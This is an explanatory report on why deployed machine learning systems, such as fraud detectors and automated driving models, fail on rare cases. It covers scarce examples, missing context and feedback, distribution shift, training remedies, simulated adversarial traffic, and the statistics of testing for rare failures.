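# Why deployed machine learning systems fail on unusual cases: too few rare examples, missing context and missing feedback

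## What a deployed model needs to know, and three ways it can lack it

A machine learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to past examples, rather than one a programmer wrote by hand. Banks use models to stop fraudulent payments, hospitals to read X-rays, and carmakers to recognise pedestrians. Many of these models do very well on average but fail on unusual cases, such as a type of fraud that turns up ten times in a million payments, or a traffic sign that appears in only a handful of training photographs.

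One way to explain such failures is to ask what information was missing, and when. Before deployment (the use of a trained model on real cases, where its outputs have consequences), the training data may have held too few examples of the unusual case. At the moment of decision, the model may have lacked context because its builders optimised it without knowing what its output was for. Afterwards, a wrong decision may have produced no signal that could correct it. This report uses the division into examples, context and feedback for convenience. It is not an established standard, and researchers have sorted the same failures in several other ways.

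### How a model comes to block a payment

Suppose that a bank's model screens 1,000,000 payments. Of these, 1,000 are fraudulent, and 10 of the 1,000 belong to an unusual kind of fraud. A missed fraud costs the bank $500 and a wrongly blocked payment costs it $5. (These are invented numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.)

To build the model, the bank gathers past payments. For each one it has some recorded facts, x, such as the amount, the hour and the age of the account. It also has a label, y, which is the true outcome: 1 for fraud, 0 for an honest payment. Without labels the bank would have nothing to check a prediction against. The mix of cases behind these data, with their frequencies, is the training distribution. A loss function puts a number on each possible mistake, and a computer then searches a family of candidate rules f for the one with the lowest average loss over the n past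 payments:

R_S(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk (the S stands for the sample of past cases) and call the search for its lowest value empirical risk minimisation.

What the bank wants is a low expected loss on payments that it has not handled yet, R(f), and nobody can compute that from the sample alone. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, splits it in two:

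R(f) = R_S(f) + [R(f) − R_S(f)]

The bracketed term is the generalisation gap. The equation is trivially true, but it helps show the assumption behind the method. Training makes the empirical risk small. The usual argument that the gap is also small depends on past and future cases being independent draws from the same distribution.

With the simplest loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the empirical risk is the share of mistakes. (In practice engineers minimise a smoother substitute, because minimising the raw count is computationally intractable even for simple linear rules.) The share of mistakes gives unusual cases very little weight. A model that approved every one of the million payments would be right 99.9% of the time and would lose the bank $500,000. A model that caught the 990 ordinary frauds, blocked no honest payments and missed all ten unusual frauds would be right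 99.999% of the time. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* makes the same point with an example of a rule that is wrong in regions where inputs almost never fall but still has an expected loss close to the best possible.

Fraud models often give a score, such as the probability p that a payment is fraudulent, and someone has to choose a rule that turns it into a decision. If blocking a legitimate payment costs $5 and letting a fraudulent one through costs $500, then blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $5 and letting the payment through has an expected cost of p × $500. Blocking is cheaper once p passes 5/505, or about 1%. If the bank treated all mistakes as equally bad, the cut-off would be 50%. A payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent would then get through, at an expected cost of $50, compared with $4.50 for blocking it.

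The bank later learns some of the outcomes. For example, a customer reports a payment she never made, the bank labels it as fraud, and the next version of the model trains on that label.

### Examples, context and feedback

Something can be missing at each of these stages, beginning with the examples. If the bank's past payments have the same mix as the million above, they contain on average one unusual fraud per 100,000 payments. What a model learns from so few depends heavily on which ones are in the sample, and it may learn nothing about them.

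More payments would not supply context. The downstream context of a model is what happens to its output: the decision it feeds, the people and systems that use it, and the consequences. A change to the model might catch all ten unusual frauds but also block eleven honest payments. This would raise the number of errors from ten to eleven but cut the loss from $5,000 to $55. The number of errors measures statistical error, and the money lost measures decision loss, the cost of acting on a prediction. Developers who know only the number of errors have a reason to reject the change.

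Missing feedback is harder to notice. When the bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was honest, so which payments get labelled depends on the bank's own decisions. This problem is known as selective labels. Approved payments can also be mislabelled. If one of the ten unusual frauds appears on a customer's statement and she overlooks it, the bank will record it as an honest payment and train the next model on that label.

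Organisations often do only narrow monitoring, which is the measurement of a system's inputs, outputs and errors while it is in use. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring approaches, found that most track only inputs, predictions and whatever labels are available. They largely ignore the system around the model, so they are short of context as well as feedback.

### Rare, extreme, odd or new

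The words for unusual cases overlap badly, and some of the confusion matters because it hides which remedy could work.

A rare event is a kind of case with a very low probability per decision, whether or not the training data contain it. "Very low" has no agreed threshold. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) argue in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* that one is unlikely to emerge, since it would vary with the vehicle, its operating conditions, the regulator and the company's own safety goals. They adopt a definition that goes back to the safety researcher Philip Koopman, under which rare situations deserve attention if they will happen often enough across a full-scale fleet to be a problem. That definition depends heavily on scale. If the unusual fraud occurs in one payment in 100,000, a small lender with 10,000 payments a month would meet it about once in ten months, while a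 bank with a million payments a day would meet it about ten times a day. There is rarely just one such kind of case. A long tail is a large number of individually rare kinds of case that together are common enough to matter. For example, a hundred kinds that each occur ten times per million decisions add up to a thousand cases per million.

Rahmani and colleagues, following earlier work, use "edge case" for a case with one condition at an extreme, such as very low visibility. A corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and a car that brakes suddenly. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably. The useful meaning of "corner case" is an unusual case, often a combination of ordinary conditions, on which a system is likely to fail. An example might be a payment of ordinary size, at an ordinary hour, to a familiar shop, from a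 phone that the customer first used that morning.

That definition depends on how the system behaves. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) uses only the data. It defines a corner case as an observation that, together with its label, has a probability close to zero under the training data, so the observation stops being a corner case once developers add examples like it. The paper fairly criticizes lists of scenes that people find difficult. One such list counted a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated driving systems on sale operate only in traffic jams. But a low probability under the training data does not mean that a model will fail, since it may handle a scene that was absent from training and fail on one that appeared several times.

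Schmidt and colleagues also concede that some dangerous cases do not fit. A child hidden behind a parked car does not appear in any image, so a driver has to rely on prior knowledge to slow down. Here the vehicle lacks context, and another million photographs of parked cars would help only if it learned from them to slow down.

"Outlier" is used even less consistently. In 1980 the statistician Douglas Hawkins defined it as an observation so far from the others that it arouses suspicion that a different mechanism produced it. *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers* (2023) quotes this definition and then treats outlier, anomaly and novelty as the same thing. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) separates the three and gives "outlier" nearly the opposite meaning. If horses are the normal cases, a Falabella (a very small breed) is an outlier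 because it is an improbable draw from the same distribution, a zebra is an anomaly because it comes from another distribution, and a new breed of horse is a novelty. Under either definition, an outlier need not be a corner case. Rahmani and colleagues point out that a strange object far from the road is an anomaly but gives the car no trouble.

The horse and the zebra do show the distinction that matters most for choosing a remedy, between a case that is rare within the training distribution and one that lies outside it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with traffic signs. A car for the European market that meets a Chinese sign has left its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its makers claim that it is safe. A European sign that appears in only a few training images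 is inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it. A model can also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training. All three can cause the same misreading on the road. Collecting more images from European streets would eventually provide plenty of examples of the rare European sign, but none of the Chinese one.

### When the mix of cases moves

A case can also become more common, or change its meaning, after training. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data a model receives later. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts it into three main kinds.

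- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, p(x), while the relation of outcome to input, p(y|x), stays the same, as when a camera model trained on daytime images goes to work at night.
- Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, p(y), while the inputs that go with each outcome, p(x|y), stay the same, as when fraud doubles but looks just as it did.
- Concept shift is a change in p(y|x) itself, as when a pattern of payments that used to be innocent becomes a favourite of thieves.

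Developers can miss all three of these gaps before deployment. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) notes that developers usually split one collection of data into a training part and a test part. The two parts then resemble each other closely, but their relation to the cases the system will meet in use is unknown or assumed.

### Other ways to sort the failures

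Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, list four sources of failure: bad or inadequate data, differences between the training and deployment environments, errors in the model itself, and poor reporting. Inadequate data is close to a lack of examples. Poor reporting, by which they mean a mismatch between what a model was for and how people use it, is close to a lack of context. Feedback is not on their list. They treat monitoring and maintenance as separate jobs that begin once a system is running. This is partly reasonable, since missing feedback does not cause the first wrong decision, but it does allow the same error to be repeated. It can also cause new errors if missed frauds enter the next training set as honest payments. Model errors do not correspond to missing examples, context or feedback. A bank could have plenty of all three and still fit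 a straight-line rule to a problem where the factors interact.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) classifies failures by whether somebody intended them. It lists eleven intentional failures, including attacks that alter an input to get a desired answer and attacks that contaminate the training data, and six unintentional ones, including distributional shift and testing under unrealistic conditions. Failures caused by missing examples, context or feedback are mostly unintentional. Fraud is hard to classify this way, because a thief who adjusts his payments until one gets through is an attacker, but the bank sees only a new kind of unusual case.

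Failures can also be sorted by where they arise. In work on automated driving that Rahmani and colleagues summarise, Florian Heidecker and colleagues sort corner cases into four layers: sensor (such as a broken camera), content (a strange object), temporal (an unexpected movement) and method (a weakness of the learning method). This is probably more useful for assigning a repair than for judging whether more data would have prevented the failure. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), by Harini Suresh and John Guttag, follows a project from data collection to real-world use and stresses that the process is a cycle, which brings it closer to the idea of missing feedback.

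The three causes don't cover deliberate attacks or ordinary software faults, although a fault can look like a shift in the data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a module that reports temperatures in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. The causes also leave out slow drift in common cases, which is a large omission. In *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), people who run deployed systems most often reported poor output, which they attributed to drift, bad data quality and unseen edge cases.

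*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a taxonomy of AI incidents, traces wrong outputs to quite different causes. Causes can also combine. For example, *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) deals with populations that differ from the training data and whose labels are only partly visible. A shift can then look harmless among the labelled cases while the model does much worse on groups whose outcomes nobody recorded.

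The same problems could combine in the bank's ten unusual frauds. The model has few examples to learn from, so it gives one of these frauds a score of 2%. The developers, who never heard about the $500 and the $5, have set the cut-off at 50%, so the payment goes through. A cut-off of 1% would have stopped it. The customer does not notice the fraud, and the bank records the payment as honest.

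## Why models learn rare events badly, and what extra data can do

Missing all ten of the bank's unusual frauds lowers a model's accuracy by only 0.001 percentage points. Few developers would notice such a small change in a test. Training also relies on an average over all cases, so the unusual frauds have very little influence on what the model learns.

Most large models today are neural networks, which learn by gradient descent. A network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The computer draws a batch of past cases and calculates a gradient for each, which shows how the loss on that case would change if each parameter moved a little. It then averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss, and draws another batch. With batches of 1,000 payments, only about one batch in a hundred contains an unusual fraud. Even in that batch,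 the fraud supplies only one of the 1,000 gradients, and the next 99 batches may undo whatever the network learned from it.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave this problem a name and a mathematical form. They had self-driving cars in mind, but the argument covers any model that learns by gradient descent. Let X be the gradient of one randomly drawn case (for a single parameter, to keep things simple). Training needs the expected value of X, written μ, and estimates it from a batch of n cases:

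μ₁ = (1/n) × (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)

This estimate is right on average, but its variance is Var(X)/n, so any one batch can point the wrong way.

Now split the cases into ordinary ones and rare critical ones, and let ρ be the share of critical cases. Suppose that the gradients of the ordinary cases cancel out on average, so that they add nothing to μ. The computer could then count every ordinary case as zero and use only the critical ones:

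μ₂ = (1/n) × (the sum of Xᵢ over the critical cases in the batch)

Liu and Feng's theorem compares the two estimates. They have the same expected value, and μ₂ never has the larger variance. With one more assumption, the variance of μ₁ is at least 1/ρ times the variance of μ₂. The assumption is that squared gradients are as large, on average, in ordinary cases as in critical ones. The critical cases then contribute exactly the share ρ of E(X²), and the proof is short:

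n × Var(μ₂) = ρE(X²) − μ² ≤ ρ[E(X²) − μ²] = ρ × n × Var(μ₁)

If critical cases are one in a million, the factor is a million. For the bank's unusual frauds it is 100,000.

Suppose, for example, that one case in a million is critical, that every critical case has a gradient of +1, and that ordinary cases have +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average gradient is 0.000001, while a single case typically differs from it by about 1. It would take about a trillion cases to reduce the random error in the average to the size of the true gradient. If the computer removed the noise by counting ordinary cases as zero, a million cases would be enough, but the network would still have, on average, only one critical case to learn from.

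The factor of a million depends heavily on the assumption about noise. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, say that this assumption is most plausible at the beginning of training, when the parameters are random and the network is equally bad at everything, and that the theorem needs it mainly to simplify the analysis. Later in training, a network usually handles ordinary cases well, so their gradients shrink. If they shrink to a tenth of the size of the gradients from critical cases, the factor in the example falls from a million to about 10,000, and if they shrink to a thousandth, it falls to about 2.

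The other assumption, that ordinary cases cancel out, has the opposite weakness, because it fails at the start of training. Ordinary driving is then teaching the network to stay in its lane and stop at junctions, so the gradients come close to cancelling only after it has learned these things. A driving or fraud model will therefore rarely satisfy both assumptions at once, and a million is closer to an extreme case than to a typical estimate. The assumptions fit better in the setting Liu and Feng know best, training simulated traffic to cause crashes, because most moments there contain no information about how to cause one.

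Deciding which cases are critical is also difficult. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone may not be enough, because a network must also be trained on near misses to learn what avoided the crash. Much of a crash recording may be useless too, since nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds. As a car becomes safer, it also produces fewer critical events to learn from.

Rarity is a different problem from the curse of dimensionality, the mathematician Richard Bellman's term for the trouble caused by large numbers of variables. Approximating a reasonably smooth function of d variables to within an error of ε on a grid takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations. With an error of 0.1, that is 100 evaluations for two variables and ten billion for ten. Rarity can cause trouble even with a single variable, such as a pressure reading that enters the danger zone once in a million measurements.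 Deep learning has handled problems with many variables well. For example, programs play the board game Go better than any human, though it has about 10^360 possible states by Liu and Feng's figure.

Driving involves both rare events and many variables, and each makes the other harder to deal with. For example, importance sampling draws rare cases more often than they occur, then corrects the result for the oversampling. It works well with a few variables, but the variance of its estimates can grow exponentially as the number of variables rises.

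### Learning from a single example

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model can lose accuracy by ignoring a lone unusual example, even though that example could be a fluke or an error. Informally, a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the model predicts that label after training on all the data, but would be unlikely to predict it after training on the same data without that example. Feldman sees a shortage of data on rare and atypical cases, more than errors in the labels, as the main obstacle to accuracy.

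An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose that there are 1,000 rare kinds of payment, that each makes up one payment in 100,000, and that the bank trains its model on 100,000 payments. About 368 of these kinds will appear in the data exactly once, another 368 not at all, and 264 more than once. The 368 kinds with a single example account for 0.37% of future payments. If a rare kind doesn't resemble anything else, the model could learn about it only from that one example. A model that did not memorise single examples would have to guess on all of those payments. If its total error rate were around 1%, wrong guesses on them could make up a large share of its mistakes.

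Later theory supports Feldman within limits. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes a proof that near-optimal accuracy requires memorising singletons, examples that are the only one of their kind, but says nobody knows how well such results carry over to more typical data sets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first to test Feldman's idea on language tasks, after earlier work on machine translation had assumed it without testing it.

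A bigger practical difficulty is that memorising does not distinguish useful examples from wrong ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of the subject, explains that models probably memorise nearly everything in the tail, including mislabelled and low-quality examples. Measuring only how strongly an example affects the model's prediction on that same example cannot tell the two apart. A useful example also helps the model with some other case, and many memorised examples do not. For the bank, a single overlooked fraud labelled as legitimate may be enough to make the model approve the next one like it.

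*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of rare features. A network that had memorised one overturned lorry and one flooded road might cope better with an overturned lorry on a flooded road. If this holds widely, a collection of rare examples would help with more than the cases that closely match them.

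### Giving rare cases more weight

The simplest remedy uses the data that developers already have. Oversampling repeats the rare cases, undersampling drops some of the ordinary ones, and reweighting multiplies the loss on each case by a weight w:

R_w(f) = (1/n) × [w₁ × loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + wₙ × loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

If each of the ten unusual frauds had a weight of 100,000, together they would count about as much as the rest of the million payments. But the model would still have only ten such frauds to learn from, and the weighting would also magnify any coincidence among them, such as six of the ten involving the same online shop.

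Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, list the drawbacks of these methods when ordinary cases outnumber critical ones by more than 10,000 to 1. Oversampling can make a model overfit, learning accidental details of the few rare examples. Undersampling can throw away too much information about ordinary cases. Reweighting often produces many false alarms. At a ratio of 10,000 to 1, even a detector that catches 99% of critical events and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary moments would raise about 100 false alarms for every real event. Liu and Feng say that existing rebalancing methods usually work only at ratios below 1,000 to 1, while ratios in driving often exceed a million to 1.

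Bai and colleagues propose reducing the imbalance in stages. A first model discards obviously harmless moments, a second classifies the rest, and a final round of training uses only episodes that end in a critical event. This approach beat older methods on two simulated control tasks, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker, though both are much simpler than city driving.

In large networks, the extra weight given to rare examples can also lose its effect. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, including the rare ones, and multiplying a near-zero loss by 100 still leaves it near zero. With the logistic loss, a common choice for classification, a case that the network classifies correctly with a large margin m (a measure of its confidence) has a loss of roughly e^(−m). A weight of 100 turns this into 100 × e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − 4.6)), so it has the same effect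 as lowering the margin by 4.6. Further training keeps raising the margins on all cases, so this fixed reduction matters less and less. Developers can preserve some of the weight's effect by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters, but no weight can add information that the examples lack.

Reweighting also requires finding the rare cases first. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) compares several ways of scoring driving data to find them. One counts how often each combination of acceleration and turning rate occurs across millions of recorded moments of expert driving, and gives rare combinations high scores. Each scene then gets a score near the top of the range for its moments, so one sharp swerve is enough to mark the whole scene as important. This method finds emergency manoeuvres without human labels, but it would miss a dangerous scene in which the driver did nothing unusual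 and was lucky. Tesla has proposed finding rare cases by comparing what its software would have done with what the human driver did, though Liu and Feng note that the details are not public.

### Simulating the dangerous moments

Developers can also create dangerous moments in a simulator. The best-known example is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in Nature by Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023). They trained a network to control the other vehicles on the road and choose manoeuvres that are likely to make the car under test crash. This tests the car but does not teach it to drive.

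Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and learns from rewards. In one experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles closest to the test car. Each vehicle had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, and the network earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. Standard reinforcement learning got stuck from the start because almost everything it tried earned nothing. They then used a measure of crash risk to remove every time step that was not critical, joined the remaining steps together, and trained the network only on those. With 99.3% of the steps removed, the network learned to cause crashes.

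By Liu and Feng's theorem, keeping 0.7% of the steps should cut the variance by a factor of about 140. That is much less than a million, but it was enough to turn a complete failure into a success. The two training runs differed only in whether they included the uncritical moments, so the result is also good evidence that the curse of rarity is an obstacle in practice.

Feng and colleagues used this approach to build a test environment and corrected its results for the unnaturally aggressive traffic. In a basic highway simulation, it needed about 2,100 times fewer tests than natural traffic would to estimate the crash rate. They also used it to test a real car, surrounded by virtual vehicles, on two test tracks. Michigan Engineering (2023) presented the benefit as much cheaper testing. The environment only tests the car, and improving its driving requires training the driving model on the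 dangerous moments too.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a system that alternates between training a driving model in a simulator and training an adversary that controls the other traffic. The adversary has to keep learning because once the driving model can handle one kind of aggressive cut-in, more examples of it teach the model little. Across six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, models trained this way had an average crash rate of 24.0%, compared with 32.0% for models trained on replays of recorded traffic and 27.9% for those trained with an earlier adversarial method.

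ADV-0's models did not do worse in ordinary traffic as a result. On replayed recordings, they crashed in 15.9% of runs, compared with 20.9% for models that had trained on such recordings. In tests on rare events from real driving logs, where the other traffic could react, the rate of near misses fell from about 90% to 63%, which is still high.

### Generating training scenes

Driving models that use camera images are harder to train this way, because a computer has to generate realistic video for every attempt. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) did it with only 50 scenes per model in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*. They used two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, which turn camera images directly into a planned path.

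Seyam and colleagues first asked why driving planners such as DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive crash. In simulated collision tests, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive in almost the same share, so more photographs of unusual vehicles would have done little to prevent the crashes. The researchers think the planners lacked examples of how to respond, and they cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time.

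They first copy the part of the planner that chooses a path and connect it to a simple overhead map of the scene, so the search doesn't need video. They use this copy to search for movements of another vehicle that would cause a collision. For each movement, they calculate a safe escape, and they discard the 15% of movements for which no escape is possible. Finally, they turn the best 50 scenes into video and train the real planner on them, with the escape as the correct answer. Each scene appears eight times in the training mix, so the 50 scenes make up nearly 14% of it, and the rest is ordinary driving. The search takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, and making the video takes another 70.

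The collision rates below come from the same simulated tests. Every type of extra data had the same budget of 50 scenes.

| Extra training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries from small deviations in the car's own path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Close passes that target no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
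| Scenes generated against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Scenes generated against the planner itself | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The choice of scenes mattered more than the number. DiffusionDrive gained almost nothing from the scripted hazards and nothing from the untargeted close passes, but its own 50 scenes roughly halved its collisions. Results on normal driving hardly changed. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue for the same approach because two identical collisions can have different causes. One planner may detect the other car too late while another attends to the wrong part of the road, so they need different training.

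Seyam and colleagues tested only two planners in one interactive simulator. Each scene had a single hostile vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. Head-on encounters remained the hardest category after training.

Another approach is to make better use of rare events already on film. Dashboard cameras record many unusual situations, but only from one angle, and many driving models need several synchronised views. In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that works out how the filming car moved and then generates the missing side and rear views. They used these views to train Alpamayo R1, a model that combines vision, language and driving, and tested it in simulations of 53 rare events such as roadworks and uncommon vehicles. Its average score rose from 0.534 to 0.748, and its collision rate fell from 58.8% to zero. With real recordings from several cameras, the model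 scored 0.764, so the generated views were nearly as good.

Most of that improvement had little to do with rare events. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen driving recordings, without the rare ones, raised the score to 0.716, which was about 85% of the total gain, and cut collisions to 11.1%. Adding the rare events raised the score to 0.748 and seemed to remove the remaining collisions, all at complex intersections. But with so few test events, that increase is weak evidence that they helped. Adding more generated data from a different source left the average at 0.748 and brought back some collisions at intersections, which Liu and colleagues put down to a mismatch between the new data and the intersections in the test.

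### Failures on hazards that are not rare

All of these remedies are based on the assumption that the model fails because it was trained on too few examples. Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) give some reasons to doubt this in *Safe2Drive*. They tested two driving models, LEAD and SimLingo, that do very well on Bench2Drive, a standard set of simulated routes. The driving score runs up to 100 and combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations. Their new test has 100 routes with hazards they call common: 75 with roadworks, 10 with pedestrians who step into the road, and 15 with people hidden behind vehicles or buildings. LEAD's score fell from 94.70 on Bench2Drive to 39.95 on the new test, and SimLingo's fell from 85.07 to 41.00. Each model collided on more than 40% of the new routes.

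Several details count against rarity as the explanation. The routes are in simulated towns that were part of the training data. Red lights are very common in city driving, yet LEAD ran one on three routes and SimLingo on six. Seven of these nine cases were in clear daytime weather. In another scene, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. LEAD's cameras showed the child 1.2 seconds before the collision, but the car alternated between braking and accelerating until it hit the child at about 21 km/h.

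SimLingo had only 0.65 seconds to react and hit the child at about 36 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 6.5 metres in 0.65 seconds and needs around 6 metres to stop, even with immediate hard braking. Driving that fast in a storm, before there was any child to detect, was probably the more serious mistake.

But a hazard that is common on real roads can still be rare in the training data, and only its rarity in the training data matters for learning. Sahu and colleagues designed the roadworks from a state transport authority's guidelines, and they do not report how often similar scenes appeared in the models' training data. They also tested the released models without training them further. The most informative experiment would be to add such scenes to the training data and then test on new layouts. Until then, rarity is a plausible explanation for much of the drop in performance on roadworks,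 which make up three quarters of the test. It is a poor explanation for the failures at red lights, unless those happened only when something unusual was nearby.

The results of Seyam and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these points. An object can be common in the training data even when some interactions with it are rare. For example, a model may have thousands of examples of pedestrians but very few in which it had to brake hard for one. Counting how often pedestrians appear in the data would not reveal this gap.

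### Whether broad pretraining reduces the need for rare examples

People learn to drive in less than 100 hours, as Liu and Feng point out, and most do so without crashing. They already know a lot about how children, lorries and ice behave. Liu and Feng suggested in 2024 that large models might get similar background knowledge from pretraining, which is training on a huge, varied collection of text, images or video before learning a particular task. A model that had already learned that children run after balls would need fewer examples of children running into the road.

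The driving research of 2026 tests this only indirectly, since none of these studies trained the same model with and without broad pretraining. SimLingo builds on a pretrained language model and LEAD does not. On the 15 Safe2Drive routes with hidden people, SimLingo successfully completed 12 and LEAD completed 7, although SimLingo had only cameras and LEAD also had radar and laser sensors. This fits the idea that general knowledge helps. But 15 routes are very few, the models differ in many other ways, and SimLingo had a lower driving score than LEAD on roadworks. SimLingo's half-billion-parameter language model is also tiny by current standards, so a larger one might do much better.

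*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from a network that had learned from large amounts of video to predict how a scene will develop, which gave it a lot of general knowledge about motion. Even after extra safety training, the finished model, NegWAM, still scored only 40.4 on a harder driving test, compared with 93.3 on a test of routine driving.

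For that extra training, Zhang and colleagues searched a library of 16,000 possible paths for each scene, looking for ones that stayed within about a metre of the human driver's path, on average, but failed a safety check. They then trained the model to avoid those paths. This raised the score on the hard test by 4.1% relative to the best comparable model and slightly improved routine driving. Even an uneventful drive usually has a dangerous path close to the safe one, so about 86% of the training scenes supplied at least one failure, and the failures did not have to come from rare recordings.

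## Why testing misses rare failures

Rarity makes models hard to test as well as to train. The obvious way to measure a model's failure rate is to run it on test cases and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is often zero, which can mean that the model is very safe or that the test was too small.

Suppose that a model fails on a share p of cases, and that the test cases are independent draws from the mix it will meet in use. The chance that all n test cases pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean test would have a chance of only 5%:

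(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. A tester needs about 300,000 cases without a failure to bound the rate at one in 100,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs about 474,000 cases to reach the same one in 100,000.

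The bank's unusual frauds make up one payment in 100,000. If its model misses all of them but gets everything else right, it has a 37% chance of a perfect score on a test of 100,000 random payments, because that is the chance that the test contains none of these frauds. The rule also assumes that testers can recognise failures. If the bank had recorded its unusual frauds as honest payments, 300,000 test cases with no apparent failure would be no evidence that the model catches them.

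*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, uses this arithmetic to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered about that distance, but few developers can test on such a scale. The software also tends to change during a long test, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

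### More uses than tests

Even a large test is usually much smaller than the deployment that follows it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give a formula for the consequences. Let m be the number of tests, N the number of uses, and e the share of cases that belong to some rare, dangerous kind. The chance that no test includes this kind is about exp(−me), and the chance that at least one use does is about 1 − exp(−Ne). The chance that the tests miss it and use then meets it is the product:

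exp(−me) × (1 − exp(−Ne))

If a type of case occurs at a rate of one in a million, 10,000 tests will contain 0.01 such cases on average, and 10 million uses will contain ten. The formula gives a probability of 0.990 × 0.99995, or 99%, that the case is absent from the tests but occurs in use. The table shows other rates for the same numbers of tests and uses.

| Rate of the dangerous kind | Average number in tests | Average number in use | Chance that tests miss it and use meets it |
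|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 10 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10% |

The worst surprises are failures with rates between roughly 1/N and 1/m. More tests narrow this range slowly. Ten times as many would lower the 99% chance of missing the failure only to 90%, and lowering it to 5% would take 3 million tests, almost a third of the number of uses. Increased use widens the range from the other end, so a product can start to fail in new ways just because more people use it.

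### Making failures more common on purpose

A tester who can't run millions of ordinary cases can use importance sampling to run fewer, better chosen ones. They come from a proposal distribution, a mix in which failures are more common. If a case x has probability p(x) in real use and q(x) in the proposal distribution, a failure on that case counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x), which corrects for the oversampling:

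estimated failure rate = (1/n) × (the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the test cases that fail)

For example, suppose flooded junctions make up one driving situation in 100,000 and a car fails at a tenth of them, so its failure rate is one in a million. A tester simulates 1,000 situations, half of them flooded junctions and half ordinary driving. The car fails in about 50. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, which is one in a million. Ordinary testing would need a million situations to produce one failure on average.

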